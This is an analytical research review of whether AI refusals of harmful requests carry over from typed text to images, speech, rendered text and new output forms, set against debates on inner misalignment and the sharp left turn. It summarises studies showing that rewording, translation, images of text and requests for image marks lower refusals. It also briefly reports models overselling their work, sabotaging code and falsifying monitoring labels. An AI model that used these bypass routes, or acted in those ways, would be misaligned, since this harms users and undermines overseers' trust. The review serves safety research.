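Newer models remain sensitive to grammar. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in different tenses, moods and voices and tested them on 16 text models with up to 70 billion parameters. With the grammatical form that most weakened each model's refusals, the share of requests that got a harmful answer at least once in ten attempts rose by 15 to 71 percentage points. Using ten attempts makes the effect look larger than it is in ordinary use. In a small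 Gemma 2 model, the increase was 60 points over ten attempts but 24 points with a single attempt.

The cause in these models lies at least partly in post-training. Klerings and colleagues examined three public datasets and found that commands heavily outnumbered other forms. They also found a feature in the small Gemma model that responds to commands. Strengthening it made the model refuse every harmful request in another form that it had previously answered, while strengthening random features made it refuse about 18% of them. Strengthening the command feature also made the model refuse roughly half to two-thirds of the harmless requests. Weakening it led to harmful answers to commands only 8% of the time, so refusal seems to have depended on both the harm and the grammar. Training on more varied sentences cut the worst failure rate from 85% to 8%, whereas an existing method for increasing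 token depth did not solve the problem.

Average effects can be much smaller. In the five commercial models that Zhou and colleagues tested, rewording or translating a request lowered the average refusal rate by 1 to 7 percentage points, depending on the change. Fewer refusals did not always mean more unsafe answers. Translation into Chinese reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals from 71% to 59%, but it also reduced unsafe answers from 15% to 8%.

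Another control keeps the picture the same and changes the form of answer the user requests. Some models can answer by marking a point or drawing a box on an image. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests that differ only in whether the user asks for a mark or a written answer. Across five models, refusal rates were on average 31 to 59 points lower for requests for marks, depending on the type of harm. The encoder cannot explain this difference, since it receives the same picture both times. The more likely cause is that safety training rarely covered this kind of output, although a model may also have reason to consider a mark less harmful than an explanation.

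### Rewriting the input as plain English

If the unfamiliar form of a request is the problem, a system can restate the request in a familiar form before deciding whether to refuse. Broomfield and colleagues had GPT-4o restate each input, including any pictures, as a plain English instruction. If the model refused the restatement, the system returned that refusal. Otherwise, the system answered the original input.

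This reduced harmful answers from 44% to 6% on the two kinds of picture request that had worked best against GPT-4o. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 13% to 17%, while a standard commercial guardrail with similar safety refused 42% of them.

GPT-4o used its ordinary image encoder to write the restatements, so the connection had delivered enough of the content. Its safety training was also good enough for it to refuse most of that content as text. The failure therefore came between receiving the content and refusing it. But besides changing the modality, rewriting requires the model to state the core intent of the request, which can remove a disguise and make the harm more explicit. It also gives the model a second chance to refuse.

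### How much of the gap belongs to the modality

In the older open models, nearly all of the failure comes from how the encoder was added. Qwen-VL-Chat's text refusals were undamaged, and ordinary rewording does not produce anything like its 81-point difference between captions and photographs. The developers had connected an encoder without extending refusal training to its inputs.

When recent models receive text rendered as an image, the part of the loss in refusals that is specific to pictures is often small. In seven of the ten VISAFE models, switching from typed to rendered text changed refusals by an amount within the range that Zhou and colleagues found for changes within text. The other three lost more than that, but less than the small Gemma model lost under the worst grammatical change. The gaps in *MMAligner* are harder to split between wording and modality, because both changed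 together.

These comparisons combine different models, requests and scoring methods, so subtracting one figure from another would give false precision. A proper estimate requires giving typed, reworded, spoken and rendered-as-image versions of the same requests to a single model and its text backbone.

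## Whether the gap shrinks as models become more capable

Qwen-VL-Chat, from 2023, responded far less safely to harmful photographs than to their captions, whereas its descendant Qwen3-VL-8B, from 2025, refused requests almost equally often whether they were typed or shown as images of text. The two tests differ, but the gap seems to have narrowed. If greater capability narrowed it, it should keep closing without much help from developers, but if extra safety training did, it may reopen whenever models learn to understand a new form of input.

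### Two predictions

The *exposure prediction* follows from mismatched generalization. Models learn to understand new forms of input faster than developers extend safety training to cover those forms, so harmful requests succeed in more forms as models become more capable.

According to the *transfer prediction*, abler models represent the same meaning more alike in every form, so a refusal learned from typed requests carries over to pictures and speech. D'Incà and colleagues found that a refusal direction computed from text also works on images, so some of this sharing already exists. (Nate Soares, who expects abilities to generalize further than alignment, and Beren Millidge, who expects the reverse, disagree about a broader version of the question.)

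Both predictions can come true at once. Suppose a hypothetical model understands 10 forms of input and refuses harmful requests in 8 of them, leaving 2 exposed. Its successor understands 30 forms and refuses in 27. The exposed share has halved, from 20% to 10%, but the number of exposed forms has risen from 2 to 3. If a model understands $U$ forms and refuses in $S$ of them, the number exposed is $U - S$ and the share is $(U-S)/U$. The share falls if the successor refuses in a larger fraction of the new forms than the original model did of the old ones, but the number falls only if $S$ grows by more than $U$, which would require developers to fix more old failures than the new forms add.

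A person who wants harmful help can try one form after another and needs only one that works, so the number of forms on which refusals fail matters more than the share. The share matters more for ordinary users, weighted by how often they use each form. Both depend on how finely one divides the forms, for example on whether handwriting and print are separate. The available studies compare a few familiar forms across models and don't attempt a count.

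### Two generations of commercial models

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* tested four commercial models on 726 prompts, and a 2026 follow-up tested their successors on the same prompts. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half were counterparts that included a picture. Annotators rated the answers without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the share of attempts that produced at least mild harm.

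| Older and newer model | Older, typed | Older, with picture | Newer, typed | Newer, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 30% | 9% | 26% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 63% | 61% | 60% | 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 31% | 47% | 33% | 35% |

The average gap between the typed and picture versions, regardless of direction, fell from 11.5 points to 3.5, but most of that drop does not support the transfer prediction. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 had been safer with pictures, and the difference disappeared because their successors gave more harmful answers to the picture prompts. Only the Qwen models changed as the prediction implies. Their rate of harmful answers to picture prompts fell by 12 points, while the rate for typed prompts barely changed.

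The prompts are also a poor test of requests that a picture conveys. In 211 of the 363 picture prompts, the harmful words stayed in the typed text beside a harmless picture. Most prompts also used persuasion, role play or other devices to get past refusals. And the increase for GPT-5 was mostly in mild harm. Ratings of "mildly harmful" rose from 4% for GPT-4o to 14% for GPT-5, while the two most severe ratings together fell from 9.4% to 5.5%. A different and smaller panel rated the second generation, which may account for some of these changes. (The study's main text gives other rates for the older models, but those in the table match its own account of how the rates changed.)

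The way models decline had also changed. Annotators recorded stock refusals in 63% of their ratings of GPT-4o and 0.4% of their ratings of GPT-5. A researcher who detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have found almost no modality gap in GPT-5, because it rarely used such phrases.

### Size, generation and reasoning

Commercial models differ from their predecessors in almost every way. Open model families allow a closer comparison because developers often release one model in several sizes. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model handled safely in *CSR-Bench*, by Liu and colleagues, with pictures and in the text versions. It also shows $d'$, which measures how well a model separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

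| Model | Safe, text | Safe, with picture | $d'$, text | $d'$, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5% | 47.9% | 1.37 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8% | 56.8% | 2.09 | 1.10 |
| InternVL3 8B | 54.6% | 43.0% | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| InternVL3 14B | 58.5% | 49.8% | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 46.4% | 1.34 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 62.4% | 61.2% | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.5% | 70.3% | 1.05 | 0.87 |
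| Qwen3-VL 4B, reasoning | 64.3% | 56.4% | 2.19 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, reasoning | 66.4% | 58.9% | 2.16 | 1.35 |

In the three families with two sizes, the larger model was 7 to 9 points safer with pictures. Liu and colleagues call the gains from size marginal, which seems to understate them. But the gap shrank by only 1 to 3 points. That change could be chance, because with 1,087 harmful requests each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The larger models were safer mainly because they were safer in both forms. The gap also doesn't track capability across families. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 8.3 points, nearly the same as the 8.9 points of the much weaker LLaVA 1.5.

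Size made more difference on rendered text. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, the gap between typed and rendered requests fell from 13 points in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to almost nothing in the 32-billion one. Small models may lack the skill to read words in a picture, so some of this drop probably reflects better reading. Larger models are also not necessarily better at picking out the right feature. In the *Deep Value Benchmark*, they did slightly worse than smaller ones at following the value over the style.

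In *CSR-Bench*, moving from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL changed the gap more than any difference in model size did. At about the same number of parameters, the gap fell from 9.3 points to 0.2. The newer model was more cautious, but it was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. It refused far more harmless requests, which lowered $d'$ with pictures from 1.04 to 0.87.

The blank-image experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of that caution comes from the mere presence of an image. They tested three generations of one open model family on harmless requests about sensitive topics. Attaching a blank image raised refusals by 8 points in the oldest model, 1 point in the middle one and 28 points in the newest, and only the last increase was statistically significant. If a model refuses more whenever an image is attached, its refusal rate on harmful images can match its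 rate on text even though it recognizes harm less well in images. The gap would then have closed without the transfer that the second prediction describes.

Reasoning is the clearest gain in capability in the table, and it widened the gap. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL answered many more harmless requests, and their $d'$ roughly doubled on text but rose by only about half to two-thirds with pictures. The share of harmful requests with pictures that they handled safely fell by 5 percentage points in the smaller model and 11 in the larger. The $d'$ values are rough because the harmless requests in *CSR-Bench* are not counterparts of the harmful ones.

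### Abilities that safety training has not reached

The exposure prediction is about new abilities, so tests on familiar forms such as rendered text can miss the predicted effect. Speech is a better test because models have learned to use information in audio that a transcript leaves out.

For explicitly harmful requests, speech fits the transfer prediction well. In *VoxSafeBench*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of such requests in English as text and 92.1% as clear speech. But it refused less often in speech when users asked it to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers. It refused 75.9% of these requests as text, the highest rate of any model tested, and only 21.1% as speech. Kimi-Audio, a weaker open model, refused about a third in either form. The words were the same in both versions, so Gemini 3 Pro was inconsistent even if one thinks a model should repeat a user's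 own account number. At least in the related Gemini 3 Flash, this probably doesn't happen because the model fails to notice the credential. When asked to classify spoken English items, it identified 98% as sensitive, and it then disclosed the secret in 89% of them.

*VoxSafeBench* also includes requests whose words are harmless but whose risk lies in the voice, such as a child asking how to use a power drill. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of such cases, and GPT-4o-Audio never did. When the researchers gave text models the same words with a note that the speaker was a child, the best of them responded appropriately 92.5% of the time. The strongest speech models could usually identify such cues when asked about them directly. The ability to hear introduced this kind of failure, because a model given only a transcript could not have known that the speaker was a child.

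New forms of output can also produce a gap. On one test set used by Shayegani and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 86.0% of harmful requests for a written answer about an image and 39.6% of harmful requests to mark the image. This was the largest gap of any model on that set, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused more often than any other model in both conditions. Most of the others refused few requests of either kind, so their refusal rates had less room to fall. A large gap can therefore appear in a model with comparatively good safety training.

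Models that operate a computer through its screen combine new inputs with new outputs. The Decoder, a news site about AI, quotes Anthropic's finding that its standard training was "likely less effective in GUI settings" (graphical interfaces). In pilot tests, Claude Opus 4.6 helped with some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations, and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, gave similar results. The article attributes the failures to the use of tools rather than to the images of the screen, but the tests do not separate the two.

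### Effort and capability

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Xander Davies uses the time the team takes to find a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards as a rough measure of robustness. That time rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. He credits the increase mainly to deliberate investment by companies. In data from a public competition, models that scored higher on a test of scientific knowledge were somewhat harder to break, but this trend was weak compared with the roughly fortyfold increase between the two models.

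His comparison within a single model is more persuasive because it holds capability fixed. Breaking the safeguards took about 5 hours for a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The developer had worked much harder on the safeguards against biological misuse.

OpenAI reports a similar effect from targeted work. In its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Astra is also more capable, so the comparison alone cannot show how much greater capability would have raised the refusal rate without those techniques.

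None of these results is specifically about images or speech. They make it less likely that a modality gap will close just because models become smarter, but they also weaken the exposure prediction, which assumes that safety training lags behind. How far it lags depends partly on how much developers invest in it, and Davies's two models show that this can change within months. Still, his team has broken every model it has tested, so a determined attacker can still find at least one exposed form.

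### Filters and the developers' own tests

Some of the investment that Davies describes goes into separate programs that check requests and answers. A test of a finished product therefore measures the model's refusals and these filters together. Suppose that the model refuses a share $r_m$ of harmful requests in modality $m$, and that a filter blocks a share $f_m$ of the rest. The product then declines

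$$P_m = r_m + (1 - r_m)f_m.$$

In a hypothetical case, a model refuses 90% of typed requests and 60% of the same requests as images, a gap of 30 points. If a filter in the product catches 80% of the requests the model doesn't refuse in both formats, the product declines 98% of typed requests and 92% of images, and the measured gap is 6 points. If the filter can read only typed text, the figures are 98% and 60%, and the measured gap is 38 points. The model's training is the same in both cases, so a change in the measured gap from one product to the next may come entirely from the filters.

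Researchers who test Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 might mistake an older model's refusals for its own. Anthropic passes queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a test made up of harmful requests could trigger it much more often. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

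Researchers can sometimes check whether a host's filters affect refusals. Zhang and colleagues ran the open model Gemma 3 12B both through a commercial host and on their own server. Refusal rates differed by at most 3 points, and a blank image raised refusals by 7 points on both, so the host did not cause the increase. Researchers can't do this check on models that only the developer can run, including both generations of GPT and Claude in the red-teaming study.

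Developers can test their own models with the filters off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such tests, including some with forbidden requests that combine text and images, on which Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The earlier GPT-5.2 card reports that OpenAI's newer models scored about the same as their predecessors on the same kind of test, and that a manual check traced the apparent failures on self-harm to the automatic grader. Neither comparison includes text-only versions of the same requests, so a higher score could mean that the gap closed or that the model became safer in every modality.

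Results from voice products are even harder to interpret. OpenAI trained its GPT-Live voice models with the same infrastructure as its flagship text models, but GPT-Live can also hand complex work to those models, and separate checks can interrupt a conversation. The safety tests allowed these handoffs to match how people use the product. On difficult prompts drawn from actual use, the new models did as well as OpenAI's older voice models or better, apart from two small declines that were not statistically significant. This also compares voice models with each other, not speech with text. The matched results in *VoxSafeBench* are more informative about transfer, even though some of its models may have had filters.

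### Training on reasons

If refusals lag because models learn them from examples in familiar forms, developers could instead teach models why a request is harmful. A model that refuses a request because it is harmful should refuse it in any form in which it can recognize the harm, so its refusals would extend to more forms as its understanding improved.

OpenAI introduced an early version of this approach, *deliberative alignment*, in December 2024. The company taught its reasoning models the text of its safety policies and trained them to reason about those policies before answering. Tests of generalization used other languages and encoded text, which changed the form of the input but not its modality. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* still says that reasoning helps models follow policies and resist attempts to get around them.

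OpenAI revised its public guidelines for how models should behave in "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026). OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment for cases that instructions do not cover, and it is exploring ways to train models on the purpose of the guidelines. The document reports no results on images or speech.

The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic and by Li and colleagues provide better evidence that training on reasons helps. In both studies, the effect extended to situations quite unlike the training examples, but still in text. None of this work measured whether the effect carries over to images or speech.

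Models that reason before answering provide some indirect but discouraging evidence. It includes the Qwen3-VL results in *CSR-Bench* and a comparison in which the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused far fewer harmful scenes than the ordinary version. Shayegani and colleagues found a more direct failure in VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it marks an image. On one set of harmful requests, the reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, yet the model marked a target in more than 99% of cases.

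But these models may never have learned to reason about safety policies, and being able to reason is different from being trained on the reasons for refusing. To test the remedy, researchers could train two copies of a multimodal model on the same typed requests, one with bare refusals and the other with refusals that explain the harm. They would stop training when both copies refused equally often on text, then give both matched images and recordings, including harmless ones. If the gap were smaller in the copy trained on explanations, and that copy did not refuse more harmless requests, this would be evidence that training on reasons carries over to images and speech better than training on bare refusals.

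## What failed refusals show about a model's values

Training a model on reasons is meant to give it values that would lead it to refuse. Some writers think failed refusals already show that current models lack such values. Jérémy Andréoletti argues this in *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, posted on the forum LessWrong on February 16, 2026. He disputes *alignment by default*, the view that capable models will come to share human values because their training data is full of them.

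Andréoletti considers only flagrant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, where the developers' intent is clear. Developers never rewarded a model for answering such a request, so the training signal was correct. Because its training data includes much of the internet, the model should also be able to recognize that answering is wrong, and companies have strong reasons to prevent it. The rule against helping people do serious harm is simple, common in the data and heavily reinforced, so if models easily learn any human value, it should be this one. Yet translating a request, changing its tense or putting it in an unusual file format can bypass the refusal, and when developers fix one weakness, people find others. Andréoletti concludes that models learned narrow proxies that produce refusals on familiar inputs.

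He doesn't mention images or speech, but failed refusals in these modalities support his argument better than most of his examples, because the request needs no disguise. One of his premises is weaker for them, since developers have reinforced the rule heavily in text but much less in other modalities. This does little to help the case for alignment by default, however, because a value that a model has really absorbed should apply to everything it understands.

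### Inner misalignment and misgeneralized goals

Developers may reward the wrong behavior, or they may reward the right behavior and the model may still learn something else. The second failure is called *inner misalignment*. *Inner Alignment*, a reference page on LessWrong, traces the term to a paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It uses the term strictly, for a trained system that is itself an optimizer (it searches for ways to achieve an objective) and whose objective differs from the one used in training. The page's example is evolution, which selected people for reproductive success but produced people who use birth control. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, uses "inner alignment" more broadly to mean that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that people can trust it in situations they can't check.

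When a model refuses a typed request but complies with the same request in speech or an image, the difference can show misalignment in the broad sense. If the model understood both versions and nothing outside its safety training explains the difference, it did not refuse the typed version solely because of the harm. This doesn't show misalignment in the strict sense, because a model can fail to refuse without having any objective of its own.

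Andréoletti also calls the failure *goal misgeneralization*, which is easier to test for. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) apply the term only when, in the new setting, a model is capable of the intended goal but its behavior fits some other goal instead. They count a model as capable of a task if a little tuning makes it do the task well. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected penalties, although it still moved skillfully around obstacles. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. Only the first failure was goal misgeneralization, because the agent with the inverted view was no longer competent at anything.

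Qwen2.5-VL, which refused about half of the harmful image requests in *MMAligner*, meets the first two conditions. A little extra training fixed most of its failures, so it could easily gain the ability to refuse, and answering the other half doesn't fit the goal of avoiding harm. But it's hard to say what other goal the model was pursuing. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, Shah and colleagues propose the goal of being informative even when the information is harmful. A model with that goal would not have refused the first half. They expect a model to do almost perfectly at any goal attributed to it, and Qwen2.5-VL does poorly at both. A more complicated goal would fit better, such as being informative unless the words make the harm explicit, but some goal will fit any behavior if it can include enough exceptions.

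LLaVA 1.5, which refused under 1% of the image versions, is a cleaner case. But the definition of goal misgeneralization requires no desire and no internal representation of a goal, so meeting it is weak evidence of what a model values. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that the examples known at the time conclusively showed goal misgeneralization only in behavior. It adds that this may not matter, because a sufficiently capable system that acts as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice. That is a reasonable point about danger, but predicting what the system will do in a new situation requires knowing what produces its behavior.

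The cause of a failed refusal also matters for predicting what better models will do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a model of the world and a separate estimate of how good each outcome is. Improving its model of the world makes the agent more competent, but if its estimate of good outcomes is wrong, it also gets better at bringing about bad ones. Similarly, better vision should restore a multimodal model's refusals if the model misses harm because its vision is poor, but if it recognizes the harm and its refusals depend on something else, better vision will only make its harmful answers more accurate. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that failures of capability and failures of goals are difficult to separate in supervised learning, which is how models such as Olmo 3 learned most of their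 refusals.

### Three objections

A critic can say that a failed refusal is only a failure of robustness, meaning that the model has the right aim but applies it unreliably. Andréoletti replies in a footnote that this doesn't fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway. His reply needs evidence that models recognize the harm they fail to refuse, which is partial for images and weaker for speech. He also assumes that anyone who knowingly breaks a rule was never committed to it, but a person can sincerely want to quit smoking and still knowingly light a cigarette.

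The objection that failed refusals reveal little about a model's values is less convincing for pictures and recordings than for elaborate bypasses. If an attacker tries thousands of inputs to find one that works, the success is weak evidence about the model's aims, because such a search would find a flaw in almost any system. That reasoning doesn't apply to a photograph of a handwritten note, which an attacker can produce without searching.

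A commenter on the post also objected that good people can do terrible things when deceived. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys a planet because adults have told him it is a simulation. A second commenter answered that the boy didn't know he was doing harm, whereas models apparently do. A third replied that many bypasses rely on a false story that would justify the answer if it were true. On this view, the model is gullible, but its moral decision is reasonable given what it believes. Such bypasses would even be evidence that the model has absorbed some morality, since a moral excuse only works on a system that responds to moral considerations. The commenters did not settle how many bypasses work this way.

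A plain picture or recording of a request contains no false context, so the user has not deceived the model, but the model could still reason its way to a false belief about the user's purpose. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that after harmless training on mathematical or coding problems, reasoning models sometimes justified answering harmful requests by assuming that the user had an innocent purpose. A picture might encourage similar assumptions, for instance that the user only wants a document processed. Researchers could look for this by comparing a model's written reasoning on the two versions of each matched pair.

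The remaining objection is that a language model isn't a single agent but can play many characters, and the helpful assistant is only the default one. Many bypasses work by getting the model to play someone else. The commenter who raised this objection says the assistant may be perfectly well aligned but no longer be the one answering, and compares asking whether the whole model is aligned to asking whether the human race is left-handed. Andréoletti accepts much of this but replies that people need the whole model to be safe. He argues that alignment by default requires a good character to be easy to train and also easy to make dominant. He takes bypasses as strong evidence that it isn't easy to make such a character dominant. He also takes them as weak evidence that it isn't easy to train one, since some bypasses work without any change of role.

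A user who sends a picture of a typed request does not assign the model a role. The picture could still change the model's character if long training on captions has taught it to act as a describer of pictures whenever it sees one. The same commenter mentions work by Christina Lu and colleagues on an "assistant axis", which they use to stabilize a model's default character. If pictures matched to typed requests moved a model's activations away from that character, the objection about character would also apply to modality failures. Until someone shows this, a defender of the model's values has to rely on the objection about robustness.

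### Two clerks

Marta and Ruth work in an office that releases people's addresses on request, and both have always refused threatening letters in English. Marta would never knowingly help someone commit violence. She receives a letter in Portuguese, which she reads poorly. She understands that the writer wants a former employee's address but misses the sentence in which he threatens to hurt the man, so she sends the address. Ruth, who reads Portuguese fluently, receives a similar letter, understands the threat and sends the address anyway.

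Marta's mistake shows at most that she was careless, not that she is indifferent to violence. She knew that her Portuguese was poor and could have asked for help. A model that can't make out a picture could likewise ask what it contains.

Ruth's conduct looks much worse, but how bad it is depends on why she did it. She may not care who gets hurt, and may have refused the English letters only because her supervisor reads English. Or the office may have trained her to check English letters for threats and to process foreign ones quickly, and she may never have connected the two routines. Or she may believe that a security team has already screened the foreign mail. Only the first explanation would show that her earlier refusals did not come from concern for others.

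If Ruth refused the next Portuguese threat after someone reminded her of the rule, this would suggest that she had the right commitment but hadn't been applying it. However, an employee who cared only about obeying instructions would also refuse after a reminder. The same ambiguity applies to the speech models in Roh and colleagues' study, which refused again once a system prompt told them to.

A model that only partly recognizes the harm in a picture falls somewhere between Marta and Ruth. Models are also harder to judge than people. People judge Ruth severely because they assume that a person's concern for others, or lack of it, affects everything she does. But a model's refusals may be a separate habit that safety training added, in which case a missing refusal shows only that the habit doesn't extend to pictures.

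By the same reasoning, habitually refusing typed requests was never good evidence of concern about harm. *Alignment will happen by default* cites Claude 3 Opus's resistance to attempts to make it harmful as a sign that the model is strongly aligned. If resistance counts in favor of a model's values, failures to resist have to count against them. A modality gap therefore mainly weakens the evidence for good values that reliable refusals of typed requests seemed to provide, which is far from being evidence of bad values.

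### Moral choices in text and pictures

A model's values should show in what it chooses as well as in what it refuses. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral choices also change with modality. They generated over 84,000 versions of 23 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and gave them to six models in three forms. The first was text. The second was a picture in the style of a video game, with the description of the dilemma written into it. In the third, the model first described the picture and transcribed its words, then chose based on its own account. The models' transcriptions were over 95% similar to the original text, so poor reading is unlikely to explain the results.

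In the text version, most models became more willing to act as the ratio of lives saved to lives lost rose. Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting went from about 0.1 when acting would sacrifice ten lives to save one, to 0.6 when it would sacrifice one to save ten. In the picture version, its probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 regardless of the numbers. LLaVA 1.6 rarely acted in the text version but almost always acted in the picture version.

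The models also became more willing to use a person as a means and to act for their own gain. The table gives examples of how each factor changed the log odds of acting. A negative number means the factor made the model less likely to act.

| Model | Factor | Text | Model's own description | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | Harming someone as a means | –0.42 | –0.24 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Harming someone as a means | Not significant | –0.02 | +0.15 |
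| LLaVA 1.6 34B | Gain for the one who decides | –0.17 | –0.05 | +0.46 |

In a dilemma where LLaVA would otherwise act half the time, a personal gain would lower that rate to 46% when the dilemma is presented as text, since $1/(1+e^{0.17}) \approx 0.46$, and raise it to 61% when it is shown as a picture.

Yang and colleagues interpret this with a theory from human psychology, in which fast intuition competes with slow deliberation, and propose that pictures trigger something like intuition. This is a conjecture, because they measured choices, not internal processes. The loss of sensitivity to numbers looks more like poor reasoning than different values, because a model that acts equally often to save one person or ten isn't pursuing a rival goal. The shift toward self-interest is better evidence of a change in aims, because it has a definite direction. But we have no special reason to treat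 a model's choices in either version of a dilemma as its real values. If its preference reverses when the same dilemma comes as a picture, it may not have a stable preference about such dilemmas.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most instructive case. It often refused to answer the dilemmas as text but almost never refused them as pictures. When it did choose, it was among the most consistent models across the three forms, both in how it weighed lives and in how it responded to personal gain, which it favored more than the other models did. Declining to discuss a dilemma isn't the same as refusing a harmful request, and the text results cover only the dilemmas it was willing to answer. Still, the case shows that a model can refuse much less in one modality than in another while its measurable preferences stay much the same.

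### Soares and Millidge

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. He expects some future system to master fields far from its training, such as bioengineering, without its good behavior carrying over to them. He calls this the *sharp left turn*.

Soares's explanation starts from the fact that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking. These lessons share a simple logical structure, much as arithmetic underlies countless facts about apples and coins, so a system learning almost anything is drawn toward general competence. Nothing comparable draws its goals toward the ones its developers intended, because a system can think well in pursuit of many different goals. A competent system also has a reason to get around its constraints, since it can't achieve much once shut down. Soares's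 main precedent is evolution, which produced people who can reason about reproductive success but did not adopt it as their aim.

Beren Millidge argues instead that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Steven Byrnes (2025) summarizes the case made by Millidge and Quintin Pope as the claim that knowing what you want is much easier than making it happen. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. A model that learns its preferences from people can therefore have preferences about things nobody can do yet, and these can guide it as its abilities grow.

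Byrnes thinks the disagreement is about the assumption that the model is robustly motivated to act on what it has learned about human wishes. Millidge's argument works if this is true, but pessimists doubt that such a motivation would survive in a system that keeps discovering new ideas and options for itself.

A modality gap is evidence about whether that assumption holds in present models. Millidge's argument requires a model to judge unfamiliar cases correctly and act on those judgments. If a model recognizes the harm in a picture and helps anyway, its judgment carried over from text but its motivation didn't. If it fails to recognize the harm, even the judgment didn't carry over, although describing a harmful picture is far easier than anything Millidge has in mind. But the refusal directions that D'Incà and colleagues computed from text also worked on images, which is the kind of transfer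 Millidge would expect.

The gap between a model's ability to read pictures and its refusal of harmful requests in them supports Soares's slogan less than it appears to. Developers trained models directly and at length to read pictures, so that ability didn't generalize from text on its own. A model trained extensively on one skill and barely on another will be better at the first, whether or not Soares is right about generalization. Encoded text is a better example for him, because GPT-4 apparently learned to read it as a by-product of pretraining.

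The mechanism Soares describes is also missing here. Another LessWrong post, *Sharp Left Turn*, stresses that his thesis is about specific dynamics that would break alignment as capabilities generalize, not just the observation that capabilities have generalized more so far. A picture of a sentence gives a model no new plans and no reason to escape its constraints. Soares would not count a shrinking gap against his view either, since he expects models to improve on measures of alignment until the turn comes. If he would expect the gap either to persist or to close, neither outcome is much evidence about whether he is right.

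Alignment by default is more vulnerable to this evidence, at least the version that says good values come easily, and more easily with scale. A persistent gap between how models refuse flagrant requests in text and in images or speech would count against it. If developers closed that gap through years of targeted work, the result would support the view only a little, as Andréoletti notes about bypasses in general. The data Davies presents also favor effort over scale as the explanation.

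### Refusing a user and acting alone

A refusal is a response to someone else's harmful aim. Soares worries about systems that do harm unasked, which requires separate evidence. There is some evidence of such conduct. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overselling their work and making up nonsensical excuses for stopping early, with no attacker involved. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI systems and coached whistleblowers.

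A model's refusals can be a poor guide to its own conduct. A model without any refusal training might explain how to make a poison to anyone who asked, yet never lie about its own work. Another might refuse every harmful request in every modality and still sabotage a project to protect a goal it had picked up in training. Hubinger considers most current models fairly well aligned, although people can still get past their refusals. He worries more about future systems, especially ones trained to pursue goals in the world over long periods, because such training rewards acquiring resources and power. None of the three routes to inner misalignment that he examines involves a user getting past a refusal.

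*Broadening the training set for alignment* distinguishes the types of decision that training covers from the contexts in which they occur. When a request arrives as an image, the model faces a familiar type of decision, whether to help, in a new context. Whether to evade human control is a different type of decision. A model could generalize well across contexts but badly across types of decision, or the reverse.

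The two appear to share some causes. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions to ordinary harmlessness training, and models then chose fewer harmful actions of their own. Research on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on narrow material makes it misbehave across a wide range of everyday questions, also suggests this. *Emergent Misalignment* emphasizes that nobody tricks the model into this behavior. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared how models represent general misalignment and a version confined to the narrow task. The general version fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance.

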